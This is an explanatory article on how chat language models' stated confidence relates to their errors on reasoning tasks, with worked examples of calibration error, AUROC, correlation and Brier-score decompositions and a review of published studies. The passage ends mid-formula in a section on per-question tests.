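# Stated confidence and error rates in chat-based language models on reasoning tasks

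## What stated confidence is and how it is compared with errors

Chat-based language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, will give a number when a user asks how likely an answer is to be right. That number is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbal or verbalised confidence. The obvious test is whether it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, 250 short logical arguments and asked whether each was "valid" or "invalid". One argument was roughly that no schoolmate of Sondra is a stepsister of Pricilla, so everyone who is not Pricilla's stepsister is Sondra's schoolmate. This is invalid because a person can be neither. A further prompt asked the model to score its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning full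 confidence. GPT-4o gave a score of 100 for all 250 arguments, but about 38% of its answers were wrong.

If a model states the same confidence for every answer, its confidence can't help identify which answers are wrong. Most models vary their stated confidence a little on most question sets, and it takes some care to work out how well that variation distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones.

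### Ways of asking

In the exchange above, the score came after the answer, in the same conversation. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared that arrangement with a prompt that asks for a guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in a single reply. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also tried a fresh session, in which the model sees only the question and a proposed answer, on the theory that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) may support this theory, since it reports that models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as the user's. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for confidence in a separate call and forbids reasoning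 or explanation, so the model returns only an integer.

Models can also state confidence in words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Tian and colleagues converted phrases into probabilities using either a survey of 123 people or the accuracy of the answers given with each phrase on held-out questions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, allowed only "certain" and "uncertain".

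Other methods infer confidence from a decision. Pawitan and Holmes asked for fair betting odds on 187 questions about causation. GPT-4o offered even odds 55% of the time, although it was right on about two-thirds of the questions, which would justify odds of 2 to 1. Pawitan and Holmes suspect it misunderstood the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds two-thirds. A model should therefore pass only when its confidence is below two-thirds, but in their data the passes barely correlated with the confidence scores the same models stated.

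A model can also be asked whether it knows the answer before it is given the question to answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) does this with a yes-or-no question, "do you know the answer?" In one of its examples, a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, but said it did not know when asked whether it knew the answer to the same question.

### Token probability and agreement between samples

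Two other quantities go by the name of confidence, and the model writes neither of them down.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The token probability of an answer combines the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses their geometric mean, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

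Token probability measures how likely the model is to produce a string of words, not how likely the claim is to be true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a claim with many possible phrasings can have a low probability in each of them. A false sentence can also have a high probability if each word follows smoothly from the last, as in Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". This is less of a problem with one-word answers such as "valid", where token probability can carry information that the stated score lacks. On the logic arguments, GPT-4o's token probabilities had a median of 0.93 and its accuracy rose with them, while its stated score stayed at 100. On factual questions, Ni and colleagues found only a weak link between the two measures, with question-level rank correlations between "certain"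 and token probability of 0.13 to 0.38.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use a hybrid method they call P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token for "True".

An experimenter can measure agreement between samples without access to the model's internals by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the answers match. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses ten runs; if seven of ten end in "invalid", the agreement is 0.7. This requires ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 1.0.

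### Ten answers, worked by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its accuracy, also called the base rate, is 0.6, and its error rate is 0.4. The table shows three sets of confidence scores the model might have stated for those ten answers.

| Answer | Outcome | Mixed scores | Constant scores | Separated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | right | 100 | 60 | 100 |
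| 3 | right | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | right | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | wrong | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| 6 | right | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 7 | right | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 8 | wrong | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| 9 | wrong | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| 10 | wrong | 80 | 60 | 90 |

Start with the mixed scores. They average 90 against an accuracy of 60%, so the model is overconfident by 30 points.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the answers given at 80, 80% should be right. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups with similar scores, find the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each one by the group's share of all answers:

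ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

Five answers have a confidence score of 100 and four of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The other five have a score of 80 and two of them are right, so the gap is 0.40. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30.

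(Papers draw the groups differently. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten equal intervals plus an extra group for scores of exactly 1.0, Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers in every group, and Tian and colleagues describe averaging squared gaps. An ECE from one paper is only roughly comparable with an ECE from another.)

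Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the level of the numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it, and despite the name it has a simple meaning: the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Answer 5, wrong at 100, ties with four right answers and outscores the other two, which earns 4 × ½ = 2 points. Each of the three wrong answers at 80 sits below four right answers and ties with two, which earns 5 points apiece. That makes 17 points out of 24, an AUROC of 0.71. Random scores would get about 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.0. (The correlation between score and correctness is another way to measure the link, with complications of its own when accuracy is very high or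 very low.)

With the constant scores, all ten answers are at 60 and 60% of them are right, so the ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding a mistake. With the separated scores, the six answers at 100 are all right and the four at 90 are all wrong. That is a gap of 0.90 on four answers in ten, so the ECE is 0.36, the worst of the three sets. Yet this is the only set in which every wrong answer has a lower score than every right one, which gives it an AUROC of 1.0.

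The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It combines the two properties but does not solve the problem with the comparison. It is 0.24 for the constant scores, 0.30 for the mixed and 0.32 for the separated.

Studies of real models have found both good calibration with poor discrimination and the reverse. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence labels with agreement between samples on 842 questions. Once converted to calibrated probabilities, the labels had about half the ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because they clustered near the base rate, but they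 also had about half the power to separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a model trained on trivia to predict which questions it could answer, then tested on arithmetic. It separated the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Training on a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, lowered the Brier score to 0.042 but raised the AUROC only to 0.987.

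Bad calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. Given some questions with known answers, one can replace each score with the accuracy observed at that score. In the table, this turns the separated 90s into zeros and reduces the ECE to zero. It doesn't help the constant scores, because they don't rank any answer above another. Discrimination is therefore the property to look at for finding errors, and a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence tracks its mistakes.

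### Who acts on the number

The clearest example is an abstention rule, under which a system shows an answer only when the stated confidence is at least, say, 90. With the mixed scores, the system shows five answers, one of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 40% to 20%. With the constant scores, no cut-off helps, because the system shows either all ten answers or none. With the separated scores, a cut-off of 90 shows all ten answers, while a cut-off of 95 would remove all four errors. This is one reason calibration still matters when someone has to choose the cut-off in advance.

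Routing sends answers with low stated confidence to a larger model or a person. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tests this for marking students' work, with a small model's low-confidence decisions passed to a larger one. Stated confidence is attractive for routing because it takes little extra computation, whereas sampling the small model many times to estimate its confidence would use up the savings that justified using a small model.

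*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found in an experiment that confidence indicators on a chatbot's answers had small effects on how much users trusted the answers before learning whether they were correct. After users learned this, high confidence on a wrong answer reduced trust more than low confidence on a right one. Users also disagreed about what the indicator meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, some as agreement among sources, and some as a sign that the AI had already checked its answer.

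### Early studies, 2022–2023

Lin and colleagues gave the first demonstration of calibrated stated confidence in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's own accuracy on that type of problem, and tested its stated confidence on other kinds of arithmetic. It clearly beat a constant guess on questions with several correct answers (a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341), but only matched one on multiplication and division (0.155 against 0.153). Most later studies asked models for their confidence without this training. Also in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but they measured token probabilities, and nearly all their models lacked the training on human feedback that chat models receive. The one model they checked that had this training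 looked badly miscalibrated until they rescaled its probabilities. They also tried training models to state a percentage but set the idea aside after early experiments, so the paper's title, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", is a poor guide to stated confidence.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that chat models' stated probabilities were often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples, in many cases with half the ECE. Their questions tested factual recall, so the study doesn't show whether this holds for reasoning. The "AUC" in their tables is not AUROC. It tracks accuracy as the model answers more of the questions, so a more accurate model tends to score higher on it. Ni and colleagues later found that token probability was a better guide than stated confidence on factual questions. Kim and Kang have since shown that such results can conflict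 because of where token probability is read. With the answers and stated scores held fixed, its average AUROC was 0.568 when read after the bare question and 0.757 when read after the prompt that had asked for confidence. Stated confidence fell between them at 0.702.

Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, did include arithmetic and other reasoning tasks, and found worse results. Stated scores were mostly between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4. Those models are now old. Michael and colleagues tested eleven later ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that confidence averaged 88% while accuracy was 79%, though most of the models were underconfident on the easier question sets.

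## What covariance and correlation do when accuracy changes

Researchers often summarize the link between stated confidence and errors with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear link. For chat models it is often close to 0. This can mean that a model's stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but high accuracy also shrinks the correlation, and so does a test whose questions are all about equally hard. Mixing easy and hard benchmarks (standard question sets) can raise the correlation to a sizable level, even if the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any single benchmark.

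### From a gap in confidence to a correlation

Let C be the stated confidence in an answer, and let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy p is the average of Z. Let m₁ be the mean confidence on right answers and m₀ the mean confidence on wrong ones. The gap between them is m₁ − m₀.

Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. This equals the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Here the product C × Z is C for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so its mean is p·m₁. The mean of C is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, and the mean of Z is p. Therefore

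Cov(C, Z) = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of Z is √(p(1 − p)), which leaves

r = (m₁ − m₀) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ sd(C)

Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation, because one of the variables has only two values, but it is the ordinary correlation formula.

The mixed scores from the ten-answer table provide a check. The six right answers have an average score of 93.3 and the four wrong ones 85, a gap of 8.3 points. With p = 0.6, the covariance is 0.24 × 8.3 = 2.0 points. The scores have a standard deviation of 10, so r = 8.3 × 0.49 ÷ 10 = 0.41.

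Some papers correlate confidence with error instead of correctness. Error is 1 − Z, so this only flips the sign of the correlation, which is −0.41 for the same ten answers.

If confidence is constant, the gap and the covariance are both zero. The standard deviation of C is also zero, so r is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. This happened on the logic arguments, where all 250 of GPT-4o's confidence scores were 100. If a table lists r as 0 for such a model, readers can't tell that its confidence never varied.

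Nearly constant confidence can still correlate strongly with correctness, because dividing by sd(C) removes the scale. The separated scores in the ten-answer table (100 when right, 90 when wrong) have a standard deviation of only 4.9 points and a correlation of exactly 1. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 5.2 points for DeepSeek V4's confidence and concludes that a model this close to constant can't show a strong correlation, which doesn't follow. A narrow range does limit the covariance, which can't exceed sd(C) × √(p(1 − p)).

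Stating the same confidence for nearly every answer limits r. Suppose a model states 100 for 98% of its answers and 90 for the other 2%, and one answer in five is wrong. Even if every answer at 90 is wrong, r is only 0.29, because nine-tenths of the errors still have a score of 100.

### The same gap at three accuracies

Suppose a model's accuracy changes but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same. Its confidence averages 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and within each group the confidence scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

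A random right answer scores on average 5 points higher than a random wrong one. The standard deviation of the difference is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so the right answer scores higher 64% of the time. This probability is the AUROC, which is 0.64 whatever the accuracy.

The correlation depends on accuracy. The variance of all the scores is 10² + p(1 − p) × 5², where the first term is the variance within the groups and the second comes from the gap between them. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation is therefore 10.3 and r = 5 × 0.5 ÷ 10.3 = 0.24. The table repeats the calculation at 90% and 98%. Its last two columns give the standard error of the AUROC in a test of 250 questions, and what happens if a user rechecks every answer that scores more than 10 points below the average for right answers.

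| Accuracy | Covariance (points) | r | AUROC | Standard error of AUROC | Rechecked answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 66% |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 18% |
| 98% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 4% |

A correlation of 0.07 on an easy benchmark can therefore reflect the same discrimination between correct and incorrect answers as a correlation of 0.24 on a hard one. The effect is symmetrical because p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, is the same at 2% as at 98%.

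Psychologists have known about this for a long time. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, compared the correlation with d, the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The conversion is

r = d ÷ √(d² + 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)))

In the example above, d is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. Even a "large" d of 0.8 gives a correlation of only 0.11 when 98% of cases fall in one group. One real example is a questionnaire on hopelessness that psychiatrists use to predict suicide. About 1.3% of the patients in the studies died by suicide, and the correlation was 0.08. If the two groups had been equal in size, the same difference in scores would have given a correlation of 0.34.

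Staff in the Canadian federal prison system rated the overall risk of 60,415 people as low, moderate or high, and recorded 109 yes-or-no facts about each person's offences. Facts with frequencies further from 50% had lower correlations with the risk rating, and that distance accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the correlations. Half the people had a previous violent offence, which had a correlation of 0.40 with the rating and an AUROC of 0.71. Only 0.6% had a previous offence against a disabled or infirm victim, which had a correlation of 0.06 but an AUROC of 0.72.

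The correlation can be well below 1 even when confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If all the scores together follow a normal distribution and every right answer outscores every wrong one, the AUROC is 1.0, but r is about 0.80 at 50% accuracy, 0.58 at 90% and 0.35 at 98%. r reaches 1 only if the model gives all its right answers the same score and all its wrong answers a single lower score.

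#### Whether this is a fault in the correlation

McGrath and Meyer see arguments both for and against the correlation, and they don't reject it as a measure. In its favour, they cite the correlation between smoking and lung cancer, which is only about 0.10 although smokers have about 11 times the risk. The low correlation reflects the fact that most smokers never get lung cancer, so knowing that someone smokes is a poor basis for predicting that they will. Against it, they point out that if the overweight share of the American population (already more than half) keeps growing, the correlation between being overweight and its medical complications will fall, even though excess weight will be no less harmful.

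Both arguments apply to language models. When newer models answer more of a benchmark's questions correctly than older ones, the correlation between confidence and errors should tend to be weaker, even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. But the last column of the table shows that low confidence also becomes less useful for finding mistakes. At 50% accuracy, two-thirds of the rechecked answers are wrong, so rechecking low-confidence answers is worthwhile. At 98%, the user rechecks about 25 right answers for every wrong one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools for predicting violent crime. With the AUROC held at about 0.70, the share of "high-risk" labels that are correct falls from about 70% when half of people reoffend to about 10% when 3% do.

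AUROC is better for comparing how well two models, or one model on two benchmarks, separate right answers from wrong ones. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar conclusion from simulations of 18 measures at different base rates. A user deciding whether a low score justifies rechecking an answer also needs the error rate.

In practice, AUROC can also change with accuracy. It stays at 0.64 in the table because the example holds the gap and the spread constant, but in real data these may change too. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined three large datasets in which people chose between two options and rated their confidence. When the choices got easier, the mean gap, the correlation and the AUROC all rose, the AUROC by 2.3 standard deviations on average and the correlation by 1.3.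 This is expected if the same evidence drives both the choice and the confidence, because clearer evidence improves both. The smaller rise in the correlation fits the formula, since p(1 − p) was shrinking at the same time. Whether language models behave this way needs to be tested, but a higher AUROC on an easier benchmark isn't proof of better self-assessment.

#### Too few errors to measure

At 98% accuracy, a test of 250 questions produces about five errors. The AUROC then depends heavily on how those five answers rank by stated confidence. Its standard error is 0.12, so a model with a true AUROC of 0.64 could easily score anywhere from 0.40 to 0.88.

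With 250 questions, the correlation's standard error is about 1 ÷ √250 = 0.06 whatever the accuracy, but at 98% accuracy the true correlation is only 0.07. The test would need about 820 questions to put that correlation two standard errors from zero, compared with 180 at 90% accuracy and 70 at 50%. McGrath and Meyer put the loss of statistical power (the ability to detect a real effect) from an uneven split at 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the proportion in one group. The loss is 81% for a 95–5 split and 92% for 98–2.

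A correlation that is "not significantly different from zero" on a nearly solved benchmark is very weak evidence that confidence is uninformative, because the test would give a similar result even if confidence were informative.

### Calibration, covariance and the Brier score

Calibration and correlation can come apart completely. To see why, put confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, so that among the answers with any given score C, a share C is right. The mean of C × Z is then the mean of C × C, and the mean of Z equals the mean of C. Subtracting the product of the means gives

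Cov(C, Z) = mean of C² − (mean of C)² = Var(C)

For a calibrated model, the covariance equals the variance of its confidence. If the model always states its average accuracy, as with the constant scores in the ten-answer table, both are zero.

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives r = sd(C) ÷ √(p(1 − p)). Suppose a model states 100% confidence for half its answers, all of which are right, and 80% for the other half, of which 80% are right. Its accuracy is 90% and its stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1, so r = 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.33. Many readers would call that a weak correlation, even though the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly at both levels.

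Research on eyewitnesses ran into a similar difficulty. Psychologists traditionally used the point-biserial correlation to measure whether confident witnesses were more accurate, and it was usually weak. According to Wixted and Wells (2017), researchers have since found, over 20 years, that confidence is usually a highly reliable sign of accuracy when the police use proper identification procedures. During that time, the legal system increasingly interpreted the research as showing no meaningful relationship.

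In the reverse case, which resembles the separated scores, a model states a confidence of 95 when it is right and 90 when it is wrong. Its correlation is 1, but at 60% accuracy its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. Like AUROC, the correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores.

#### Yates's decomposition

The Brier score mixes these properties together, and the psychologist J. Frank Yates worked out how to separate them. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, splits the score into four parts:

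Brier = p(1 − p) + Var(C) + (mean C − p)² − 2·Cov(C, Z)

The first part depends only on how accurate the model is. The next is the variance of its confidence, and the third is the square of its overall over- or underconfidence. Covariance is the only part that lowers the score, and Yates regarded it as "the heart of forecasting skill". Applied to the three sets of scores in the ten-answer table, the formula gives:

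| Scores | p(1 − p) | Var(C) | (mean C − p)² | 2·Cov(C, Z) | Brier | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | undefined |
| Mixed | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.300 | 0.41 |
| Separated | 0.240 | 0.002 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.324 | 1 |

The constant scores rank first because they avoid the penalty for overconfidence, even though they are the only set with no covariance. The separated scores have the highest covariance, but they rank last because their average of 96 is so far above the 60% accuracy.

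The p(1 − p) term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between tests. Yates gives the example of two doctors who estimate the chance that patients have a disease. Doctor A has a lower, and so better, score than Doctor B (0.13 against 0.23), but 10% of A's patients have the disease and 45% of B's do. Subtracting p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B, leaves +0.04 for A and −0.0175 for B. B did better than someone who always states the disease's frequency among that doctor's patients, and A did worse.

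The same thing happens with easy benchmarks. GPT-4 stated 100% confidence on every grade-school maths question and got 93.6% right, which gives a Brier score of 0.064. That is far better than any score in the table above, but always stating 93.6% would have scored slightly better, at 0.060, so GPT-4's stated confidence did nothing to improve its score.

One oddity of the formula is that variance in confidence counts as a cost. Removing all of it would also remove the covariance, as Yates noted. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, avoids the confusion by regrouping the terms so that none can be negative:

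Brier = (sd(C) − sd(Z))² + 2·[sd(C)·sd(Z) − Cov(C, Z)] + (mean C − p)²

Confidence is now ideal when it varies as much as the outcomes do, has a correlation of 1 with them, and has the right average. For the separated scores, the middle term is zero, so the whole 0.324 comes from the other two terms, 0.194 because the scores vary too little and 0.130 because they are too high on average. Recalibration would remove both of these faults of scale.

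Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that these decompositions assume forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. When the questions mix politics and economics, how often "option A" happened means little. Tests of language models avoid part of this problem because the event is always "this answer is right", but p and the covariance are still averages over whatever questions the researchers included.

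### What the questions allow

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let P be its true chance of getting a given question right. Even with the exact value of P for every question, a model couldn't predict whether a particular run would be correct.

Suppose confidence carries no information about the outcome beyond what P already gives. Then for any combination of C and P, the outcome Z averages P, so C has the same covariance with Z as with P. Writing that covariance as r(C, P) × sd(C) × sd(P) and dividing by the standard deviations of C and Z gives

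r(C, Z) = r(C, P) × sd(P) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

The correlation is the product of two factors. The first is how closely confidence follows the true chance of success, which is what researchers usually want to know. The second, sd(P) ÷ √(p(1 − p)), depends on how much that chance varies between questions. This second factor reaches 1 only if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong.

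If a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, sd(P) is zero and so is r, however well the model estimates that chance. The earlier model that states 100% or 80%, and whose stated confidence always matches its chance of being right, has r(C, P) = 1, but its correlation with the outcomes can't exceed 0.33. Its AUROC is 0.78, the highest possible with the same information.

Medical statisticians allow for this when they simulate patients. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), using the simulated patients' true risk of an event as the score gives an AUROC of only 0.80 when 10% of them have the event, so a prediction method that reached 0.79 would be doing almost as well as possible.

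The condition about "no information beyond P" can fail when a model scores its confidence after answering, because the model can look at its answer. It might have a 50% chance of solving an equation, but then substitute its solution back in and find that it doesn't work. Its confidence would then carry information about this particular run, and the correlation could exceed the limit. This is a reason to ask for confidence after the answer rather than before, at least on problems where checking is easier than solving.

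#### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice tests also limit AUROC, because a model can be right by luck. Althoubi (2026) works out this ceiling in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a study that compares the same models with reasoning on and off.

Let c be the chance of a lucky guess, which is 0.25 with four options. Assume the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then p = K + (1 − K)c, so

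K = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Of its right answers, a share K ÷ p comes from knowledge and a share (1 − K)c ÷ p from luck. At best, confidence ranks every known answer above every wrong one. It can't rank a lucky guess above an unlucky one except by chance, so those pairs earn half a point on average:

ceiling = K ÷ p + ½ × (1 − K)c ÷ p

Althoubi applies this to Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model got 38.6% right, so K = 0.136 ÷ 0.75 = 0.181, which means 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The ceiling is 0.470 + ½ × 0.530 = 0.735.

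Althoubi observed an AUROC of 0.605 using agreement among eight samples as the confidence signal. That is about 45% of the way from a useless signal, at 0.5, to the best possible one, at 0.735. The signal would seem barely to work if it were compared with a maximum of 1.0. The same ceiling of 0.735 would apply to a stated score.

Lucky guesses are more common when a question has only two options. GPT-4o judged about 62% of the logic arguments correctly as "valid" or "invalid". If it had known some answers and guessed the others at random, its AUROC could have been at most 0.69. On open-ended problems such as "find the value of x", a lucky guess is very unlikely, so the maximum AUROC is close to 1. An AUROC from a multiple-choice test is therefore not directly comparable to one from an open-ended test.

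The ceiling depends on the assumption that models either know an answer or guess. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower it. That holds only if the model does at least as well as chance on every question, and models can do worse when a wrong option is plausible. If a model always picks the same wrong option, its chance of success is near zero, and a good confidence signal could reflect this. Althoubi's data suggest that this happens. When Gemma-3-12B got a GPQA-Diamond question wrong more than once, two of its wrong answers matched 62% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among three wrong options. So 0.735 is a useful yardstick but not a strict limit. None of the study's 16 model-benchmark combinations exceeded its ceiling, and the closest was 0.094 below.

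### Pooled benchmarks and favourite answers

The formulas so far treat the questions as one set. Many studies pool several benchmarks, and the correlation then combines two kinds of association. Within a benchmark, the model may be less confident on the questions it gets wrong. Between benchmarks, it may be less confident on the harder one overall. The law of total covariance separates them. With B for the benchmark a question comes from,

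Cov(C, Z) = average of Cov(C, Z) within each B + Cov(mean C in B, accuracy in B)

Suppose a model is tested on two benchmarks with the same number of questions. On the easy one, its confidence averages 95 and its accuracy is 90%. On the hard one, its confidence averages 85 and its accuracy is 50%. Within each benchmark, confidence has a standard deviation of 5 and is uncorrelated with correctness.

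The within-benchmark part of the covariance is zero. For the between-benchmark part, the benchmarks' mean confidences are 5 points above and below the overall mean of 90, and their accuracies are 0.2 above and below the overall 0.7. The covariance is therefore 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. The variance of confidence is 25 within the benchmarks plus 25 between them, so its standard deviation is 7.07. The standard deviation of correctness is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458. The correlation is therefore r = 1 ÷ (7.07 × 0.458) = 0.31.

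That correlation is higher than any in the table of three accuracies, even though the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either benchmark. Pooling the benchmarks also raises AUROC. If the scores in each benchmark are normally distributed, AUROC is 0.50 within each one and 0.70 for the pooled set.

The pooled correlation also depends on the share of questions from each benchmark. If nine-tenths of the questions came from the easy benchmark, the same model would have a correlation of 0.18.

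Pooling can also hide a real signal. Suppose the model's confidence is 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones within each benchmark, but its average confidence is 8.5 points higher on the hard benchmark than on the easy one. The within-benchmark and between-benchmark parts of the covariance then cancel, and the pooled correlation is zero. For a related reason, Rahnev used data from only one level of difficulty when assessing how precise the various measures are.

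A between-benchmark association could help a user decide to trust the model more on school arithmetic than on research physics, but it doesn't help them find which of ten physics answers are wrong.

#### When confidence follows the answer

The same law applies however the questions are grouped, including by the model's answer. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) use this in *Answer or Defer?* to explain a strange result with brain scans. They showed eight models that can read images 3,888 MRI slices and asked whether each showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. About 1,200 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers. For all eight models, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness had opposite signs for patients and volunteers, although for two models it was close to zero among the patients.

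Let q be the share of "yes" answers. Their lemma splits the covariance into three terms:

Cov(C, Z) = q(1 − q) × (mean C on "yes" − mean C on "no") × (share of "yes" right − share of "no" right) + q × Cov(C, Z) among "yes" answers + (1 − q) × Cov(C, Z) among "no" answers

The first term is positive if the answer the model states more confidently is also the one that is right more often. This can happen even if the model can't tell which particular answers are wrong. The other two terms show whether, among identical answers, the right ones get higher confidence scores.

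Google's Gemma-4-12B is the clearest case. Its confidence averaged 0.97 when it said "yes", whether or not there was a tumour, and 0.905 when it said "no", again whether or not it was right. The volunteers had no tumours, so every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right. The more confident answer was always the wrong one, and the correlation was −0.82. Among the patients, "yes" was right more often than "no", so the same habit gave a positive correlation. Pooling everyone gave −0.46, which describes neither group. (Sabbaghziarani and colleagues treat their explanation for the patients as exploratory, because they had detailed averages for only four models and some of those combined both groups.)

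Reasoning tests with fixed answers can show the same effect. If a model is always a little more confident when it says "valid" than when it says "invalid", the sign of its correlation may depend on how many valid arguments the test contains. Computing the correlation separately for each answer removes this effect and shows whether the confidence score helps someone who can already see the model's answer. For two of the eight models, accepting every "tumour" answer from the patients' scans, regardless of confidence, covered more slices than any confidence cut-off could while keeping errors to 20%.

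## Question-by-question tests of chat models on reasoning problems

In 2024 Pawitan and Holmes compared confidence with correctness, question by question, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and older GPT-4-turbo, and for Mistral Large 2. They used 250 formal-fallacy questions, which ask whether an argument is valid; 187 questions about causation; and 46 puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics. The causal questions tell a short story and ask whether one event caused another. The answer counted as correct is the one a typical person would give, so a wrong answer isn't always a mistake in logic.

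Besides asking each model for a confidence score, they asked it to think again and noted whether it kept its answer.

### Scores on the causal questions

GPT-4o and one other model gave a confidence of 100 on every fallacy question, so the correlation between confidence and accuracy can't be calculated for either model on that set. Confidence scores varied on the causal questions. The table shows each model's accuracy on answers with confidence below and above 95, and the correlation that each pair of accuracy figures implies.

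| Model | Accuracy below 95 | Accuracy above 95 | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 80% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 71% | 72% | 0.01 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 56% | 71% | 0.11 |

The conversion treats confidence as having only two values, high and low. If q is the share of answers with high scores and p is the overall accuracy, then

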